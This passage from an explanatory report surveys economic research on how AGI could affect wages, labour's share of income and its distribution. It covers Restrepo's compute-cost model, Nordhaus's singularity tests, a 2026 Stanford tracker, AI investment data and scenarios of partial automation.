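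In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) gives a more concrete account of where wages would settle. He assumes that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power can do what a person does, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

Under these assumptions, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves. Suppose that doing an hour of a surveyor's work takes computing power worth $30 in other uses. No employer would pay the surveyor more than $30 for that hour, and if computers are already doing some surveying, competition among employers brings the wage up to $30. The wage does not fall to zero, because computers always have other uses, but it no longer rises just because the economy grows.

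Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become infinitely valuable, for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the economy grows. He suggests that this includes the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, which the rest of the economy depends on, though people may work alongside them. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of this work for people, because the number of people is fixed and any essential work that only they did would hold back everything else. Supplementary work, which isn't essential, may stay entirely human. The standard reply could therefore still be right that people will have jobs, but this work pays poorly, because firms would automate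 it if it paid more than the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce it.

The labour share falls to zero because computing power grows faster than the population. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. With about 8 billion people alive, human brains would still supply over 99% of total computing power. But the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, it would match humanity's computing power in about eight years and exceed it a thousandfold about eight years later. Some of Restrepo's estimates of the brain's computing power are up to a thousand times higher, which would add another eight years.

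Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced as they used to, they could earn their old wages there. A competitive economy that uses everyone efficiently must therefore pay them at least as much outside the zone. The proof covers workers as a whole, so some of them can still lose. It fails if the zone needs land or energy, because the workers would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both, however.

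The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because his economy before AGI has no computing power. In the worked example of Korinek and Suh's model, the wage rose, then fell by nearly four fifths from its peak to where it had started. That outcome still satisfies the guarantee.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only when it becomes worthwhile, and Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, a breakthrough can suddenly eliminate the wage premium for a skill.

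When AGI also does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages keep rising, because discoveries make both people and computers more productive. If computing power grows by 20% a year, and discoveries become harder to make at roughly the rate given in one estimate cited by Trammell and Korinek, output grows by about 27% a year and wages by about 7%. Workers would get richer at a pace no rich country has sustained, but their share of income would still fall towards zero.

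### If some physical work resists automation

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that labour can keep a positive share of income. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is often easier for machines than seeing, walking and handling objects. Bara supposes that at least some essential physical work would take infinite computing power to automate. Under that assumption, if physical work has an exponent of 0.5 in the production function, labour's share settles at 50% however many computers there are.

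This denies Restrepo's first premise, that every kind of work has a finite computing cost. It is not enough for physical work to be very expensive to automate, as Bara's own numbers show. He makes it ten million times as costly as cognitive work and lets computing power grow by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, when the labour share goes to zero. (A permanent ceiling on computing power would also protect labour, but that denies Restrepo's second premise.)

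An infinite cost is hard to defend on computational grounds, since a human brain controls a pair of hands with finite computing power. The obstacle would have to lie in motors, materials or energy. Like an endless tail of complex tasks, such an obstacle would protect labour only by preventing AGI. Bara's argument does not cover what would happen to labour if AGI did arrive. Still, physical workers receiving half of all income for 80 years would matter a great deal to anyone alive at the time.

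### Who receives the income

If wages fall, people who own machines or land will not necessarily become poor. But ownership is uneven, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on income from capital.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, identify two ways new technology can lead to inequality. Innovators may earn more than their innovation cost them, especially when patents or a dominant position keep competitors out. The innovation also changes the value of everyone else's labour, capital and land.

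A small economy illustrates the change in prices. It has 100 workers and 100 units of ordinary capital, and output is the square root of capital times labour. Then 300 machines arrive, each doing the work of one person. Later, ordinary capital quadruples as well.

| | Before | Machines arrive | Capital catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Workers' pay | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Income of machine owners | 0 | 75 | 150 |
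| Income of other capital owners | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Workers' share of output | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

When the machines arrive, workers lose half their pay, and owners of ordinary capital double their income without doing anything. Korinek and Stiglitz show that for each small addition of machine labour, existing workers lose exactly as much as the owners of other inputs gain. If capital then grows in proportion to the added labour, pay recovers, but workers' share of income does not. If the other input is land, its supply cannot grow to match, so landowners keep the gains.

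After the machines arrive, owners are 125 better off, leaving aside what the machines cost to build, and workers are 25 worse off. If owners gave workers 25, nobody would be worse off than before, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such a transfer is efficient as well as fair. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have insured against this loss, and the innovators would now be paying the workers. Nobody sold such policies, partly because it is hard to write a contract about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

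The high taxes needed for redistribution can discourage investment and invention. If too much is lost this way, workers may end up worse off whatever the government does. In the example, this would happen only if more than four fifths of the owners' gains were lost in the transfer to workers. Korinek and Stiglitz also point to things that governments can tax without discouraging investment or invention. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, and a tax on windfalls from existing capital cannot stop people from having built it, provided that officials can tell old capital from new. For innovators' surplus, they suggest stronger competition policy and shorter patents, which lower prices sooner but may slow innovation.

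Sharing land rents could by itself give everyone a substantial income. If output grew a thousandfold and land rents were still 5% of it, they would be fifty times the economy's entire income today. Restrepo suggests also treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns.

Korinek and Stiglitz consider Luddism "a rational response" for workers who lose out and are not compensated. Because the gains are going to other people, such workers have reason to resist the machines even if they don't believe in a lump of labour.

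Innovation can hurt nearly everyone when markets function badly. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression. On this reading, better farming methods drove down crop prices, and ruined farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities. They also stopped buying manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too.

A democracy in which most voters are workers might well insist on compensation, and Korinek and Stiglitz think far-sighted innovators would support it to protect their own position. But a single innovator has little effect on inequality and gains by avoiding tax. In the Industrial Revolution, owners also had a reason to back public education, because they needed skilled workers. Owners of machines that can do all work would lack that reason and would have more money to resist taxes.

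## Whether economic data show the change approaching

Some growth models also imply that certain statistics should start to change before machines take over production. Nordhaus used this idea to test whether an economic singularity is near. Fast progress in computing is not enough to cause one, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. If information capital, meaning computers and software, is a gross substitute for those inputs, firms keep shifting towards it as it improves, and growth accelerates. If it is a gross complement, the other inputs limit production, and better computers eventually make little difference.

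The results and figures below come from Nordhaus's January 2017 draft of an article he published in 2021. The published article's tests, as listed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), match the draft's, and the conclusion is still that the singularity is not near. An earlier version seems to have had a partly different list. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes a test of whether investment goods were getting cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate, which they were not.

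### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, capital can take over production only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. He could not reliably distinguish it from one, so he called this test ambiguous. Information capital seemed to replace other inputs more easily, although the elasticity for equipment may have dropped below one since 2000. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity between capital and labour at one or below, but even that would not rule out a singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which data and capital build on each other until growth becomes unbounded, without the elasticity above one that Nordhaus's model requires.

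If the change were approaching, productivity growth should also be rising. Nordhaus looked at total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth in the United States peaked in the 1950s and was only about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014, so this test was negative. Even a rise would have been weak evidence, since many other things can raise productivity.

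If information capital is replacing labour, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income. Capital's share of American income did rise, by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by almost 0.5 after 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. At the recent pace, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. But housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise, and Nordhaus did not show that computers contributed to it.

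His model also predicts that the ratio of quality-adjusted capital to output will rise faster and faster. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960, so the test was negative. The Stanford lab leaves this test out because the ratio could move either way. It might rise if firms accumulate machines before the machines add much to output, but it would fall once machines drive growth by themselves, because each unit of capital would then produce more.

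If the change is approaching, information capital should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Its share did grow, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, although the share of computers themselves had recently declined. Nordhaus counted this test as positive, but at the growth rate of 1960–2012, information capital would not become dominant within a century.

The sixth test concerns mismeasurement. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agreed that they understate output in some sectors, such as mobile phones. But he reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics record, industries that use them should have unexplained productivity gains. He found no broad sign of such gains up to 2014, so this test was also negative.

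Two results are weakly positive, three are negative and one is ambiguous. Extrapolating from the two positive results, Nordhaus put the singularity at least 100 years away. His estimate works better as evidence that no acceleration had begun than as a forecast, because he extended past trends at a steady pace and a singularity would by definition break them.

### The readings in 2026

Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. The Stanford lab updates its tracker monthly and follows 12 series, some from Nordhaus's list. For each, it estimates the trend up to 2019, then simulates the values that would be likely if the trend had stopped in 2010. A current value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the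 20th counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity, of output per hour and of energy use; capital's share along the supply chain, for electronics and for the sector where it is highest |
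| Contradictory evidence | None |

The supply-chain series test whether machines are close to making machines without human help. The lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital and how much goes to workers, across all stages of production. If no stage needed people, owners would receive the whole dollar. Capital's share is flat or falling slightly, so Ricardo's remark that machinery needs "the assistance of men" still holds.

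Six of the 12 series show mild or strong evidence. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the series were independent, one would expect two or three. But several series overlap, and because the comparison is with 2010, a series can count as strong merely by continuing an old trend, as both of the strong ones do. The lab finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Mismeasurement may matter more now than it did in 2014. Epoch AI (2026), in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, estimated that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia, the chip designer, generates there. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. But better accounting might not be enough. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technological progress could speed up enormously with little change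 in real GDP growth. One reason is that statisticians weight each good by its share of spending, so a good that becomes almost free gets almost no weight, however much people use it.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Investment may change before output does, because it depends on what firms expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put it at about $755 billion for 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP.

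Wachter and Wachter assume these companies expect at least to break even, and ask how productive AI would have to become for them to do so. In their model, the capital firms want rises in proportion to productivity. The spending projected through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. This would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030, roughly ten times the estimates from studies that count automatable tasks.

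They then add two years with a 50% chance of another jump of the same size. At the top of the resulting range, the AI sector makes up 39% of the economy, and AI adds 58 points to growth by 2030 according to their abstract, or about 40 according to their introduction. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* treats the higher scenarios as tail cases, not central forecasts. The 50% represents maximum uncertainty, so the investment data support those scenarios much less than they support the first jump.

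Even the first jump reflects only what companies seem to believe, judging by their spending, and those beliefs may be wrong. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and many investors lost their money. Companies may also be spending to keep up with rivals. Wachter and Wachter assume that wages adjust without friction, so their results don't show what a boom would do to workers.

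### Wages under partial automation

Autor and Kausik estimate that more automation would raise pay in twelve industrial countries. Their estimate depends on a trade-off in which automation, for a given amount of capital per worker, lowers labour's share of income but raises output. The wage is therefore highest at some share between zero, where the wage would be zero, and one. They find that all twelve countries are above that share. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by about 2.4%.

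This estimate supports the standard reply as long as machines take over only some tasks. In terms of Korinek and Suh's model, the twelve countries have not yet reached the point where wages peak. But the estimate applies to small changes from present conditions and uses data that end in 2021 or earlier, so it cannot show what happens when no task needs a person. It also assumes competitive markets. If labour's share is falling because large companies have gained market power, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall with it.

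The estimate also depends on the unit in which capital is measured, because its formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked. The estimate uses dollars and euros. With a larger unit, such that each hour of work had exactly one unit of capital, the logarithm would be zero, and the same formula would imply that a 1% fall in labour's share lowers wages by 1%. The claim that wages peak somewhere in between is therefore more secure than the claim about which side of the peak these countries are on. Trammell and Korinek give a separate reason to expect gains at first, which is that while labour is scarce, automating another task has the same effect as making workers more productive.

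Korinek and colleagues show how widely the effects of partial automation could vary by 2030. In their modest scenario, output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, annual growth is less than half a percentage point higher, and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points higher. In the substantial scenario, output is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, still below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations falls behind pay elsewhere in every scenario, but only slightly in the modest one.

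Korinek and colleagues do not attach probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment about 4% lower by 2030.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted effects so far are consistent with either a modest change or the very beginning of an extreme one.

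### How much warning the data could give

Trammell and Korinek raise an objection that applies to all tests of this kind. If the change begins with AI automating research, it could be far advanced before wages or output respond. They estimate that, with efficient enough software, Nvidia's chips could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which would match the number of human researchers in the world. Yet spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of American GDP, so research effort could multiply while the national accounts hardly changed. Since this theory predicts uneventful data, such data are at most weak evidence against it.

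One reply is that a discovery does not replace workers until firms put it to use. To automate physical work, firms would have to build robots, factories and power stations, and this construction should show up in investment, electricity use and the supply-chain series. Trammell and Korinek's own analysis partly supports this reply. On one standard estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, automating research alone would not sustain even steady exponential growth with a constant population. But estimates for semiconductors and software make explosive growth look more plausible. Office workers might get less warning than builders or nurses, because firms can run new software on equipment they already own.

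In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by 15 percentage points in about four years, roughly eight times as fast as capital's share rose after 2000. Economists would almost certainly notice such a fall, but only as it happened, so the warning might not be very useful.

Interest rates might move earlier, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. The Stanford tracker rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier version and as mild evidence by July 2026. Economists disagree about how much rates should rise. Wachter and Wachter find that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about the boom makes people save more as a precaution. But Windfall Trust notes that Chow and colleagues (2026) suggest a large effect. If Wachter and Wachter are right, the lack of a large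 rise in rates is only weak evidence that the change is not approaching.

Measures of AI itself may provide earlier warning than either. Trammell and Korinek cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks AI systems can handle has been doubling about every seven months. They also cite evidence that capital's share of AI research is growing at an accelerating rate. Both are direct evidence of whether research is becoming automated, but neither shows how soon firms in the rest of the economy could do without people.

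Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, evidently does not think governments should wait for the statistics. On 13 July 2026, less than two weeks after the tracker's July update, he, Korinek and two other economists released *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. Its backers include sixteen Nobel laureates.
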